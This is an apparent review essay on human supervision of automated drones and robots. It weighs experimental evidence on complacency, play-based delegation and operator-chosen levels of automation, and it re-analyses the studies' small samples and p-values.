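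Contrary to the prediction, Williams found no significant effect of automation on responses to failures, on spotting traffic or on knowing where the starting point was. Participants with the automated route did report less time pressure. Sound appeared to matter more. Four of the 16 participants without it took more than five seconds to respond to an engine failure, while all 16 with it responded in time.

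Four slow responses are too few to test a theory of complacency. Suppose that all four had come from the 16 people with the automated route and none from the 16 who changed course themselves, the most extreme result possible. The probability of that split by chance is

$$\frac{\binom{16}{4}}{\binom{32}{4}} = \frac{1{,}820}{35{,}960} \approx 0.051$$

and an equally extreme split in the other direction is just as likely, so Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. Williams used a chi-squared test, which is less exact with such small counts and by which a split of four to none does pass the threshold. That is how his finding about sound came out at 0.033. Anything short of a complete split would have failed on either test, so the absence of an effect of automation tells us little.

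The task also lacked most of the conditions thought to produce complacency. Participants supervised a single drone that followed its own route, so they had few of the competing tasks that matter in Parasuraman and Manzey's account. Even a participant who had stopped monitoring the heading could respond to a failure in time once the number turned red or the alarm sounded. Williams suggested that the flight may have been too short or the task too simple, although he noted that complacency had appeared after only 20 minutes in an earlier experiment.

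When the heading control failed, the drone drifted off course before the warning came on. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the drift and pressed the recovery button before the warning. None of the eight pilots with sound did so, nor did any non-pilot in either condition. These numbers are very small, but Williams also saw some participants move the cursor over the button and wait there for the warning. They had evidently noticed the failure but wanted the system to confirm it before acting, so their response times alone would make them seem slow to notice it.

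### More help from RoboLeader, for some people

The US Army Research Laboratory took a different approach to supervising several vehicles. With its RoboLeader software, the operator deals with one assistant instead of instructing each robot. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) examined how much of the work RoboLeader should do.

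Thirty people each played the commander of a convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when intelligence reports or obstacles required it. Meanwhile, they searched camera views all around their vehicle for armed people and vehicles among unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers. They therefore had competing tasks, which Williams's participants did not.

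Each person completed three missions of about 25 to 40 minutes, one at each level of assistance. In the first condition, RoboLeader did nothing. In the second, it kept the vehicles properly spaced. In the third, which Wright and colleagues called fully autonomous, it also proposed new routes, but the commander had to approve them and could change them. The simulation froze five times in each mission so that the person could answer a question about the situation.

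On average, more assistance improved performance and reduced workload, but the effects differed between people. Wright and colleagues tested participants' spatial ability, for example by asking them to judge whether two drawings could show the same cube from different sides. People with low spatial ability performed better with each increase in assistance, while those with high ability did worse at the highest level than at the level below. Participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention also benefited from more assistance, but the others did not.

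Awareness followed a similar pattern. With RoboLeader's help, people with low spatial ability answered the questions nearly as well as those with high ability. Automation did not reduce their awareness, probably because it relieved them of work that had taken attention they needed to follow the mission. Advocates hope a good play will do the same.

These results are one of the better reasons to think that a single fixed setting will suit some operators badly, but they do not show that operators would choose the right setting for themselves. A person with excellent spatial ability might leave route planning to the automation because it is tedious, and perform worse as a result. The findings about individual differences are also less certain than the average results. Wright and colleagues divided 30 people into high and low groups by two tests of spatial ability, self-rated attention and video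 game experience, then compared the groups on several outcomes. With that many comparisons, some differences will arise by chance.

The experiment measured awareness, workload and success in finding targets. It did not measure how often people approved a bad route, so it could not show whether the drop among people with high spatial ability was due to complacency. They may have stopped keeping track of the route because RoboLeader was planning it, or they may have found its proposals harder to work with than their own plans.

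### Accepting wrong suggestions

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined that question with the same kind of convoy. This time the software proposed detours, some of them wrong, and the researchers counted how often people accepted wrong proposals and rejected good ones.

The level of automation stayed the same throughout. The software suggested a change and carried it out if the person approved. Each participant was assigned to see one of three amounts of the software's reasoning. The map showed possible dangers only on the convoy's current route in the first experiment, and also on the proposed detour in the second.

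When people knew only about their current route, seeing the software's reasons made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. But adding a further, ambiguous piece of information made them accept more wrong suggestions, perform worse and match their trust less well to the software's merits. In the second experiment, access to the reasons made little difference to complacency. The ambiguous information again went with worse performance, and also with quicker decisions, which suggests that people were thinking less about the choice rather than struggling with it. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment.

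Not every wrong acceptance in the first experiment was necessarily complacent. An operator who can see the dangers on her own route but has no information about the detour has limited grounds for overruling software that may have more information. Wright and colleagues recognised in earlier work with RoboLeader that an operator may accept a suggestion because she has stopped checking or because she rightly judges that she lacks the information to reject it. Showing her the software's reasons could reduce wrong acceptances in either case, by prompting her to check or by giving her information to check with. The second experiment, in which she could compare the two routes herself, is therefore the better test of complacency, and showing the reasons helped little there.

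The first experiment complicates the case for delegation because it changed how readily people accepted bad advice without giving them more control over the automation. Similarly, an operator who calls a play may catch more errors because the interface shows her the plan and its purpose, and a fixed system with an equally informative display might do as well.

### How much room flexibility has to help

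The best-supported harm in these simulations is misdirected attention. Automation and its displays changed where people looked and how they spent their time, sometimes so badly that they flew drones through threats shown on an adjacent screen. There is also reasonable evidence that people accept wrong suggestions from route-planning software, especially when its explanations are ambiguous.

The evidence on awareness is mixed. RoboLeader's help raised it for people with low spatial ability, and the MIT ratings were best in the most automated condition partly because the software did the work being rated. Neither the MIT nor the aviation experiment showed that complacency grows with the level of automation, but neither could rule it out. The trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found could easily exist among drone supervisors and go undetected in data with only eight wrong targets or four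 slow responses. The experiments also do not show that Jamieson and Skraaning were wrong about complex work.

None of these studies tests flexible automation, because the experimenter decided how much the software would do and the participant could not change this during the mission. RoboLeader's users worked at all three levels of assistance, but in an order the researchers set. Approving or vetoing a particular action is not flexibility in this sense either. The super-active operators could stop an attack, but they could not tell the software to leave all further firing to them.

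Mitchell and colleagues ended by proposing a similar approach, which would keep the super-active version's good performance on routine work but use a different level of support for critical events, perhaps with the system making the switch. Testing adaptable automation in their simulation would require a group who could turn automatic firing on and off for each drone, and a group of yoked partners. Each group would need many more than three people, and the test would need many more cancelled targets.

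## Play-based delegation and plays that do not fit

The RoboFlag experiments gave operators the control that participants in the fixed-automation studies lacked. In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, set waypoints by hand or do both. The delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. People did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. Compared with restricted interfaces, flexible ones helped people who had four robots but not those who had eight. The outcomes in the paper's abstract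 are mission success, completion time and workload. None of these directly measures awareness or complacency, because a team can win even if its operator has lost track of a robot.

### Plays for drones

Shaw and colleagues (2010) had operators direct three simulated drones at three levels of delegation, and aimed to evaluate both the benefits and possible drawbacks of delegating. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, cite that experiment and later work by Miller, Shaw and colleagues (2011) as evidence that plays help with mission tasks and workload, compared with manual control or with automation that handles one drone at a time. Their summary does not cover how many automation errors or display changes the operators noticed. Comparing levels of delegation also mainly tests how much a single command should cover, and doesn't test delegation against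 automation whose role the operator cannot change.

Fern and colleagues ran an experiment on a simulator the US Army had developed for research on controlling several drones. Six pairs of young men shared a pool of up to five drones and searched two neighbouring areas, one urban and one suburban. Their top priority was dealing with high-value targets, followed by tracking military vehicles, marking civilian ones and answering chat messages. The researchers compared manual control with tools for managing the cameras and with plays that controlled both flight and camera, for example to keep watch on a road.

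Plays produced the most accurate work and the highest overall score, which weighted each task by its priority. This is useful evidence that plays help people carry out a mission, but weaker evidence about awareness, because the comparison was with people who had to do more of the work themselves. Each pair also shared its drones, so one partner could catch what the other had missed, and we can infer little from a pair's good score about how closely either man was monitoring.

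Six pairs are also very few. Suppose that each pair had tried both plays and manual control, and that the researchers counted only which arrangement each pair did better with. If all six did better with plays, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance would be

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

counting both directions. If five did better and one did worse, it would be about 0.22. Many targets per mission make each pair's score more precise, but they cannot show how much other pairs would differ. All 12 men also played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had any experience as a pilot or drone operator.

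Fern and colleagues explain that a play lets the operator hand over a job such as watching a road and turn to other work, such as identifying targets in the camera pictures. This probably accounts for much of the gain in performance. But the other work also competes with monitoring, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* linked that competition to complacency. The more a play frees the operator from watching a drone, the less likely the operator may be to notice that it is doing the wrong thing.

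### No play, or the wrong one

Before their experiment, Fern and colleagues predicted that the value of plays would depend on how well the available ones suited the task. Miller, Shaw and colleagues had studied this dependence in a project for the Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate. They used the term "non-optimal play environments" for situations in which the operator needs the vehicles to do something for which there is no play, or only one that fits poorly.

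They worried about four effects on operators: complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias. On the valley patrol, an operator whose "photograph vehicle" play has worked twenty times may stop checking it, or may expect the next photograph to be just as good and interpret an unclear picture to fit that expectation. If plays have been setting the waypoints for weeks, she may have become slow at setting them herself. If the menu offers a play with roughly the right name, she may choose it even though the map shows that it will not work, which would be a form of automation bias because she would be following the menu over the map.

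Their project produced a classification of these situations and three experiments that explored some of them. The published abstract distinguishes a missing play from a poorly fitting one but lists no further categories. It also contains no results, so it does not show how often operators kept an unsuitable play, switched to manual control or missed the problem, or whether practice with plays weakened their manual skill. According to the abstract, plays help in the situations their designers customised them for, and their effect elsewhere is a question to investigate.

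A missing play and a poorly fitting one make different demands on the operator. If the valley operator needs a drone to follow a boat and the playbook has no play for that, she will probably notice at once, because she has looked for one and not found it. The outcome then depends on whether she can still do the job by hand. If a play exists but fits poorly, she may not notice the problem, because the drone carries out the play as expected.

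It also matters when a play stops fitting. If the play is already wrong when the operator calls it, for instance because it sends the drone to photograph the lorry from a side where trees block the view, she has a chance to see the problem while choosing. If the play fits at first but the lorry drives off ten minutes later, she has to keep comparing the plan with what is happening to catch the problem.

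### A photograph from the wrong side

Suppose a play sends the nearest drone to a marked position, has it photograph the vehicle there from the south, and brings it home. The vehicle is a lorry parked against the north wall of a barn, so a photograph from the south will show only the cab and perhaps a corner of the load. If the operator calls the play anyway, the drone will carry it out as designed, but headquarters will not be able to tell from the picture what the lorry is carrying.

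A mission log would record that the operator used an unsuitable play and did not correct it, but not why. She may not have noticed the barn, or she may have noticed it but forgotten that the play always photographs from the south. Either would be a failure of awareness. But she may also have understood the problem and judged the play good enough.

Whether that judgement was sound depends on the costs. Suppose planning the flight by hand would take her two minutes longer than calling the play, and a useless photograph would mean a second trip costing six minutes. If she values all those minutes equally, she should accept the play whenever

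$$\text{chance of a useless photograph} \times 6 < 2$$

which means whenever the chance is below one in three. If she put it at one in five, the expected loss from using the play was 1.2 minutes, and calling it was the better decision even though the photograph turned out badly. Now suppose the lorry is about to leave, so that a useless photograph would be as bad as losing 30 minutes. The play is then worth using only if the chance of failure is below one in 15, and the same choice becomes a mistake.

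Her decision also depends on the interface. If she could adjust the play in 20 seconds so that it approached from the north, she would remove most of the risk. Accepting the play unchanged would then be hard to justify in either case, unless drone 3 needed her during those 20 seconds. An experimenter who forbids adjustments may therefore report many sensible decisions to accept a poor play as complacency.

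An operator may call a play that does not fit because she missed the mismatch or because she accepted it. The most direct way to find out which is to stop the simulation after she calls the play, but before the drone arrives, and ask what the photograph will show. If she answers "mostly the barn", she has noticed the mismatch. Asking after the photograph comes back is much less informative, because by then anybody can see what went wrong. The question may alert her, so the experimenter should not count what she does next as a normal response.

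Changing the stakes offers a way to learn something without asking. People who have noticed a mismatch should abandon the play more often when a failure would be expensive, while people who have not noticed have no reason to change their behaviour. Let $n$ be the share of operators who notice and $a$ the share of those who knowingly accept the play. Then

$$\text{share keeping the play} = (1-n) + na$$

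In a hypothetical experiment, 16 of 20 operators keep a play that does not fit when a useless photograph matters little, and 6 of 20 keep it when a useless photograph matters a lot. If everyone who notices the poor fit gives up the play when the stakes are high, then 14 operators noticed and 6 did not. If 14 also noticed when the stakes were low, 10 of them knowingly kept the play. A researcher who looked only at the low-stakes mission would have seen 16 apparently complacent operators, although only 6 were complacent.

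The calculation is valid only if high stakes don't affect people's attention, but they may well make people look harder. If so, more than 6 would have missed the problem when the stakes were low. The freeze and the change of stakes have different weaknesses, so an experiment that used both would be more convincing than one that used either alone.

### Noticing that a plan has stopped working

Some evidence on how people notice such failures comes from a group that borrowed Miller's term "playbook" but did not help develop his interface. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems on the same screen. They sometimes steered the robot themselves and sometimes laid a trail of waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck, and in half of the conditions an alarm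 and a flashing icon signalled that it had stopped.

Without the alarm, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot when it was following waypoints than when they were steering it. The delays were short, with averages within about three seconds, but the result matters for the case for plays because people were slower even though they had chosen the route themselves and knew where the robot should be going. Knowing the plan did not keep them watching the robot once they had arithmetic to do. The comparison was with steering by hand, however, and people whose robot followed a route chosen by software might have been slower still.

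The alarm removed the difference because software can easily detect that a robot has stopped moving. The drone photographing a barn has not stopped, and the software registers the play as a success. An alarm would help there only if the operator had specified the photograph's purpose in a form the software could check against the result. Otherwise, the operator has to catch a poorly fitting play through unprompted checking, the kind at which the people with waypoints were slower.

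Another experiment shows what people may do when they have no suitable play. Goodrich and colleagues had 23 people direct three robots to a series of goals, by steering a robot remotely or by naming a destination and letting it find its way. The researchers expected people to attend to the robots in turn. In the most complicated mazes, people who had to steer two or more robots could not keep up that way. They did better than the researchers' model predicted because they instead spread the robots across the maze, sent each one only to nearby goals and ignored the rest.

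They had in effect made up a simple play of their own, which the researchers compared to zone defence in sport. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will not always cling to whatever the designer gave them. The operators deliberately left distant goals alone because pursuing them was not worthwhile, but an outside observer could easily mistake this for neglect.

A play can also fit the situation but end before the person gives another command. In a further experiment, 11 people each directed three robots that had to tag three opponents. Tagging an opponent required two robots to be close to it at once. One command moved the whole team to a chosen point. In one version, the robots stopped and waited after they arrived. In another, each robot chose its own next action, such as wandering in search of an opponent. At random times, a game of Tetris interrupted the task, and the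 person could neither see nor direct the robots while playing.

The robots spent more time near opponents in the version in which they continued on their own. Awareness could not have helped during the interruptions, so this result concerns the design of the command more than the operator's alertness. It suggests that designers should decide what a vehicle does when its play ends, rather than assume the operator will be there to give the next order. Goodrich and colleagues cautioned that their choice of configurations allowed only general observations about the effects of autonomy.

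The team command could also mislead an operator who knew it only by name, because calling a play gives her useful expectations only if she knows what the play does. The command was supposed to preserve the robots' formation, but each robot planned its own way through the maze. In all but the simplest mazes, they arrived from different directions and were in formation only at the end. An operator who expected them to travel together might think something had gone wrong when nothing had, or might count on two robots being side by side when they were far apart.

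### Who chooses the failures

Miller co-authored the RoboFlag paper, Shaw and colleagues' paper and the Army-sponsored work on unsuitable plays, and his company owns the Playbook trademark. The results still deserve to be taken seriously. Developers know their interface better than anyone, and these developers deserve credit for looking for situations in which theirs would do badly. Parasuraman, who also co-authored all three, had spent years documenting complacency and was unlikely to be biased towards finding none.

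A study of poorly fitting plays depends heavily on the developers' choices, because they write the plays, decide what will go wrong and determine how obvious it will be. A mismatch that sends a drone in the opposite direction is easier to spot than one that makes it photograph the wrong side of a lorry, yet either could serve as an example of a play that does not fit. A more independent test would have one team write the playbook and another write the missions without having seen it. Some plays would then fit badly because nobody had foreseen the situation.

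Fern and colleagues' experiment comes from outside Miller's company, which makes its favourable result more persuasive, though several of its authors had published with Miller before. It tested plays that the researchers had provided for the mission, so it gives little idea of what happens when the plays do not fit the mission.

A fair test of the claim about awareness also needs a group with fixed automation, because fixed automation can also be wrong for the situation. Software that photographs every vehicle from the south will fail at the barn whether the operator called it as a play or the designer set it to run automatically. Missing the mismatch half the time with plays would count against delegation only if operators with fixed automation missed it less often.

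However, the two groups would have different incentives to look. An operator who can change the approach gains something by spotting the barn, while one who cannot may see it and go back to the radio. Measuring awareness by counting corrections would make the second operator seem unaware of the barn even if she had seen it. Both groups therefore need a separate key for reporting what they see and an equal reward for using it.

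Studies of manual skill need the same comparison. An experimenter could test everyone's ability to set waypoints, have some people work with plays and others by hand for several weeks, and then test them all again. If the people using plays got worse, that would show that doing less by hand weakens the skill. But people using fixed automation would also get little practice, perhaps even less, since they could not choose to fly an easy mission themselves. The experiment would need a third group using fixed automation to show whether the loss comes from plays in particular or from automation in general.

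## Experiments that give or withhold the operator's choice

A few experiments come closer than the play studies to isolating the effect of choice, because they compare people who could decide something about the automation with people who could not, or who let the system decide. Depending on the experiment, operators could choose the goals of a mission planner, the path of a camera view, when to replan, how to divide work with a detection aid, or how much explanation appeared on the screen. Operators who could choose did better in some of these experiments and no better, or worse, in others.

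### Setting goals for a mission planner

The most favourable result comes from *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, a study by Clare, Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let operators change an automated planner's goals during a mission. Thirty students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles: two drones and a boat that searched for targets, and an armed drone. Software on the vehicles divided up the tasks by a kind of auction, so operators could not choose where to send a particular vehicle. Operators identified the targets the vehicles found, approved every missile launch, created search tasks, and accepted, rejected or modified the planner's proposed schedules.

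A planner of this type scores each possible schedule with an objective function, which is a weighted sum of the mission's goals. For ten participants, the designers had fixed this function in advance. Another ten could choose one goal at a time from a list of five: covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The last ten could choose any combination of the five. A selected goal had a weight of 1. An unselected goal had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 so that the planner would never schedule an attack the operator had not asked for.

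Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes, and for the first ten minutes they forbade any attack.

Clare and colleagues measured awareness by asking operators questions about the mission in a chat window and scoring the answers. They also measured how accurately operators relabelled four of the ten targets, which were first marked "unknown" and later identified in messages as friendly or hostile. Both groups that could set goals relabelled the targets more accurately than the group with the fixed formula (p = 0.003 for those who could combine goals and 0.019 for those limited to one).

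The people who could combine goals answered the chat questions best. Clare and colleagues list p-values of 0.057 for the comparison with the fixed group and 0.013 for that with the one-goal group, but their text describes these the other way round, so they may have swapped the two. The one-goal group answered no better than the fixed group (p = 0.551). The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed.

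These p-values are probably too small. Each person contributed two missions, but Clare and colleagues' overall tests of awareness treated the results as 60 independent observations instead of 30 pairs, and the comparisons between groups appear to do the same. In the worst case, each person's second score would equal the first and add no information. Dividing the test statistic by √2 would then roughly correct for the double counting, raising the p-value of 0.003 to about 0.04 and that of 0.013 to about 0.08. The right values lie between the reported and worst-case figures, so the relabelling result is still fairly well supported, but the chat result is rather weak.

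The groups also differed in ways other than choice. The fixed formula rewarded different things from the formulas other participants could build, so the planner may have given the groups different schedules. Clare and colleagues leave open whether participants simply set better weights than the designers had. Participants who could set goals also saw the list of goals every time they opened the scheduling screen, which may have reminded them of their orders. A yoked group that watched the same goals change without controlling them would have shown how much of the benefit came from control.

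The one-goal group is the most interesting of the three for the theory of delegation. Its members changed the planner's goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. They answered the chat questions no better than people who could change nothing, although they should have been the best informed if directing the automation keeps people aware. Three of the ten also destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, compared with none of the 20 people in the other groups (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03). Each of the three had to make destruction the planner's only priority and then approve the launch, so a single misclick could not have caused the strike.

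The participants who could set only one goal at a time did find more targets than the others in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders made finding targets the main priority. Their control suited orders with one main goal. When the orders had several parts, they had to keep switching between goals to get an acceptable plan, and four of the ten complained about this in writing.

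Setting goals did not seem to take much attention. The groups were busy for similar proportions of the mission and rated themselves about equally busy. At two points in the changing mission, people who could combine goals answered a chat message faster than people with the fixed formula, which suggests they had some spare capacity. These results are evidence against the worry that delegation takes more attention than it saves, at least when a setting lasts for several minutes.

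The people who could combine goals also rated their performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, although their mission results were no better. An operator who overrates her performance may see less need to check the automation. The experiment could not show whether that happened, because the simulated sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm, and Clare and colleagues planted no failures.

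### Control over timing

The Air Force experiment described earlier, on switching between the cameras of two simulated drones, offered operators a much smaller choice. During a gradual transition from one camera to the other, they could decide where to point the high view and when to begin the descent. Ruff and Calhoun thought this might help because landmarks are easier to find from high up, and the results suggested that it did.

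However, as they acknowledged, extra viewing time might explain the benefit. An operator who spent six seconds at the top had three times as long to find a landmark as someone with the automatic version. Ruff and Calhoun report neither the number of participants nor the size of the advantage, so readers cannot judge how much extra viewing time would explain it.

It is also unclear whether better camera decisions mean better awareness. *Get-in-the-Zone (GITZ) Transition Display Format* (Lefebvre, Wright and colleagues, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which participants switched from one drone to another, with or without a gradual transition. With the transition, they rated their awareness higher but did no better on a question that tested it during the mission. They found targets only slightly faster, but they moved the camera more efficiently, with a more accurate first movement and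 a shorter path to the target. The transition may have given them a sense of direction that they could use with a joystick but could not put into words, or that lasted only a few seconds. Steering may have a similar benefit.

Control over timing can also hurt performance. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied people supervising several simulated vehicles with a planner that prompted them, at one of three rates, to consider a new plan. People could follow the prompts or ignore them and replan when they liked. Those who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative gave themselves more work, and their vehicles accomplished less, than those who followed the system's timing.

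However, the participants decided whether to follow the prompts, so the comparison does not test the effect of giving or withholding choice. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better, but they may have been better at the task for other reasons and had less need to replan because their missions were going well. The system's timing was not good in itself, since frequent replanning raised workload and lowered performance. The experiment is stronger evidence that some operators intervene too often than that designers should take the decision away from them.

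### Choosing how much help to take

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, obtained the least favourable result, in a task without vehicles. Students watched for lines on a screen and listened for tones, and had to judge whether each lasted a short or a long time. Lines lasted 125 or 250 milliseconds, and tones 200 or 250. An aid that was right 90 per cent of the time also judged each one.

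In the first experiment, 36 students chose how to share the work with the aid and could switch at any time. They could work unaided, answer first and revise after seeing the aid's answer, or let the aid answer and have three seconds to veto it. They could also divide the work by side, answering first for lines and tones on the left and using the veto for those on the right. In the second experiment, 32 other students were assigned an arrangement, with half answering first and half using the veto.

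Thropp and colleagues concluded that people performed better with an assigned level of automation than with one they could choose. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.14 for lines and 2.16 for tones in the first experiment, where people could choose the level, and 1.37 for lines and 2.84 for tones in the second, where the level was assigned.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Thropp and colleagues did not assign people at random to the two experiments and report no statistical test of the difference between them. The averages from the first experiment also combine the answers people gave on their own with their final answers after seeing the aid's, while those from the second include only final answers. When people who could choose judged lines and tones together, their final answers for lines had an average d′ of 1.25, which is within sampling error of 1.37. The gap for tones is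 too large to attribute to the difference in averaging, since seeing the aid's answers raised d′ for lines in that task by only 0.21.

Only the students who could choose were able to work without the aid. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from how much help people had rather than from their freedom to choose it. Thropp and colleagues suggest that managing the options took effort, that people failed to notice when they needed more help, or that they preferred a way of working that was not the most effective. The experiments do not distinguish among these explanations.

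Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran a stronger comparison, in which every participant worked both with and without a choice. Participants made a series of separate decisions about uncrewed vehicles rather than supervising them continuously. On each of 150 simulated missions, a student decided which of two vehicles to send, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover it. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 80 per cent of the time, and the student could accept or reject its recommendation.

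Participants could choose only how much the aid explained. The brief display showed how much weight the aid gave to each of the three criteria. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion and how it had calculated the scores, including the effects of rain and other conditions. When the aid was wrong, it had left out one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect, so a careful reader of the full display could find the error. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people who had asked for an explanation to read it more thoroughly than people who received one without asking.

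Each of the 73 students in the first experiment had 50 missions with the brief display, 50 with the full one and 50 on which they could choose. When they could choose, they chose the full display on 39 per cent of missions. Twelve never chose it and four always did. They were told that errors on missions marked as high-risk would reduce their bonus, but this made no significant difference to their choices. They could tell good recommendations from bad ones about equally well in all three conditions, and they rated their workload higher in the part where they had to choose.

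The full display did not improve accuracy in that experiment even when everyone received it, so letting people choose it was unlikely to help. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students and a design closer to their earlier work, in which fuller explanations had been useful. They no longer mixed the two displays within a block of missions. Participants who had a choice could call up the full display with one click at any time, and did so on 43 per cent of missions. Having the choice again did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, but this time it did not increase workload.

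With 88 people tested in every condition, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between two conditions extends about 0.2 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit of choice but could easily have missed a small one. Tatasciore and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment on the question, also with uncrewed vehicles. In it, people either requested explanations as they needed them or stepped through all of them in a set order. Those who could request explanations decided faster and reported more trust, but were about as accurate as the others.

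### Does it matter what the operator chooses?

If the argument for delegation is right, some choices should help more than others. An operator who sets a planner's goals has to think about what the mission needs. A student who lets an aid judge the lines for her only has to think about how hard they are, and someone who asks for a longer explanation does not commit to a plan. On this view, the MIT experiment tested delegation, while the other two tested something that only resembles it.

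The one-goal group at MIT is a problem for the otherwise consistent pattern across experiments. Its members chose the mission's goals more often than members of any other group but improved on only one of the two awareness measures. Goals were the right sort of thing to choose, but the control did not let them express their goals well. Perhaps a choice improves awareness only when the operator can state her whole intention and then leave it in place. This is a conjecture formed after the results were known, and each group had only about ten people.

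In two Air Force experiments on simulated drones, Ruff and Calhoun had people assign new tasks to the vehicles and then plan routes for them. People did better when the level of automation was similar for both steps than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode awareness, since people with mixed levels sometimes acted on a mistaken belief about what the automation was set to do. An operator who can set the level of each task separately could cause the same confusion by choosing different levels. Thropp's students seem to have sensed this danger, because they spent very little time in the arrangement that treated left and right differently.

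### Do people choose well?

Even a useful option does no good if people pick it at the wrong times. Thropp's experiment allows a rough check, because the aid's reliability was the same throughout. If it was right for 90 per cent of both short and long lines, anyone who accepted all its answers would have had a sensitivity of

$$d' = z(0.90) - z(0.10) = 1.28 - (-1.28) = 2.56$$

which is about twice what people achieved on the lines in either experiment. The students who could choose had this option all along: they could select the veto arrangement and then never use the veto. They did select it more often for lines than for tones, and more often when they had to judge both, so they moved in the right direction. They did not go nearly far enough. For tones, people with an assigned level scored 2.84, above the aid's own 2.56, so human judgement added something there and handing everything over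 would have been a mistake.

The shortfall persisted when settings were assigned. Students given only the veto setting averaged 2.27 across lines and tones, so on balance they would have done better to accept every answer from the aid. People also misjudged when to overrule the aid, so poor choices of level can explain only part of the shortfall.

The students in Tatasciore's first experiment chose more sensibly, judging by their own ratings of difficulty. Before deciding which display to use, they rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10. The average was 5.54 for missions on which they then asked for the full display and 3.86 for the others. It is less clear whether they needed the full display on those missions. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that participants may have misjudged the difficulty or their own ability, but decline to conclude that they asked for too little explanation.

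Their averages give a hint. With the brief display, people accepted 88 per cent of the good recommendations, and with the full display 92 per cent. If they had picked the full display at random on 39 per cent of missions, and choosing had no effect of its own, the expected figure would be

$$0.88 + 0.39 \times (0.92 - 0.88) \approx 0.90$$

The actual figure was 0.91. A similar calculation for the general tendency to agree with the aid (lower numbers mean more agreement) predicts −0.37, and the actual figure was −0.42. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they are consistent with each other. They suggest that if choosing had any effect, it made people more willing to agree with the aid and no better at telling when it was wrong.

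People may also judge a plan by standards that the experimenter does not measure. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned drone missions in advance and could sometimes adjust the weights of five factors. The instructions said to judge plans by mission time and the value of the targets, and the best plans by those measures came from the version in which nobody could change the weights. Yet participants rated the version with the most control highest, and explained afterwards that they had also considered things such as risk. This could be poor discipline or good judgement, depending on whether the risks were real, and a commander might well prefer the lower-scoring plan.

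### Awareness and accuracy are different outcomes

In the MIT experiment, choice improved awareness but not mission results. Thropp and Tatasciore found no benefit from choice, but they measured only the accuracy of decisions and did not test what people knew about the situation. Choice might therefore improve awareness in all these tasks without improving decisions in any of them, which would be consistent with the moderate link between awareness and performance found elsewhere. Kidwell et al. (2012) did include a change-detection test, but compared levels of automation set by the operator with levels set by the system.

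The camera experiment fits this division less well, because its benefit lay in decisions about where to point the camera. The two outcomes are also hard to separate at MIT. To relabel a target correctly, an operator had to read a message, connect it with a symbol on the map and remember to act. An error could therefore mean that she did not know the target's identity, or that she knew it but had not yet changed the label. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the group with the fixed formula was slower to answer a message at two points in the mission.

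The most relevant measure of complacency in these experiments is how often Tatasciore's students rejected a wrong recommendation. This rate did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment, and in the first it was highest, by a small margin, with the brief display that students could not change. Each student saw only about ten wrong recommendations per condition, so the individual scores are coarse. The finding is consistent with the team's other work. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note that fuller explanations can make people more accurate but also more inclined to agree. When the team combined the fixed-display results of six experiments, the gain in accuracy came from people accepting more good advice, and they did not reliably reject more bad advice.

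Thropp's experiments could have provided a second measure. The aid handled the tones by itself while students judged the lines, or handled the lines while they judged the tones, and students could press a reset button if they noticed it making mistakes. Comparing how often each group pressed the button after an error would have come close to testing whether choosing one's own level of automation makes people more watchful, but Thropp and colleagues do not report this comparison.

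## Levels changed by the operator and levels changed by the system

When an operator controls the level of automation, the level changes during the mission, and that change might help no matter who makes it. A new level can draw the operator's attention back to a task that had become routine. Early laboratory work found that people monitor automation better after a temporary return to manual control, even when they do not choose the moment. If flexibility helped only through such changes, designers could have the system make them and spare the operator the effort of deciding.

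### Help for operators who miss changes

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested changes that the system made. Sixteen young adults carried out five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions in which a drone and a ground vehicle followed routes the experimenters had planned.

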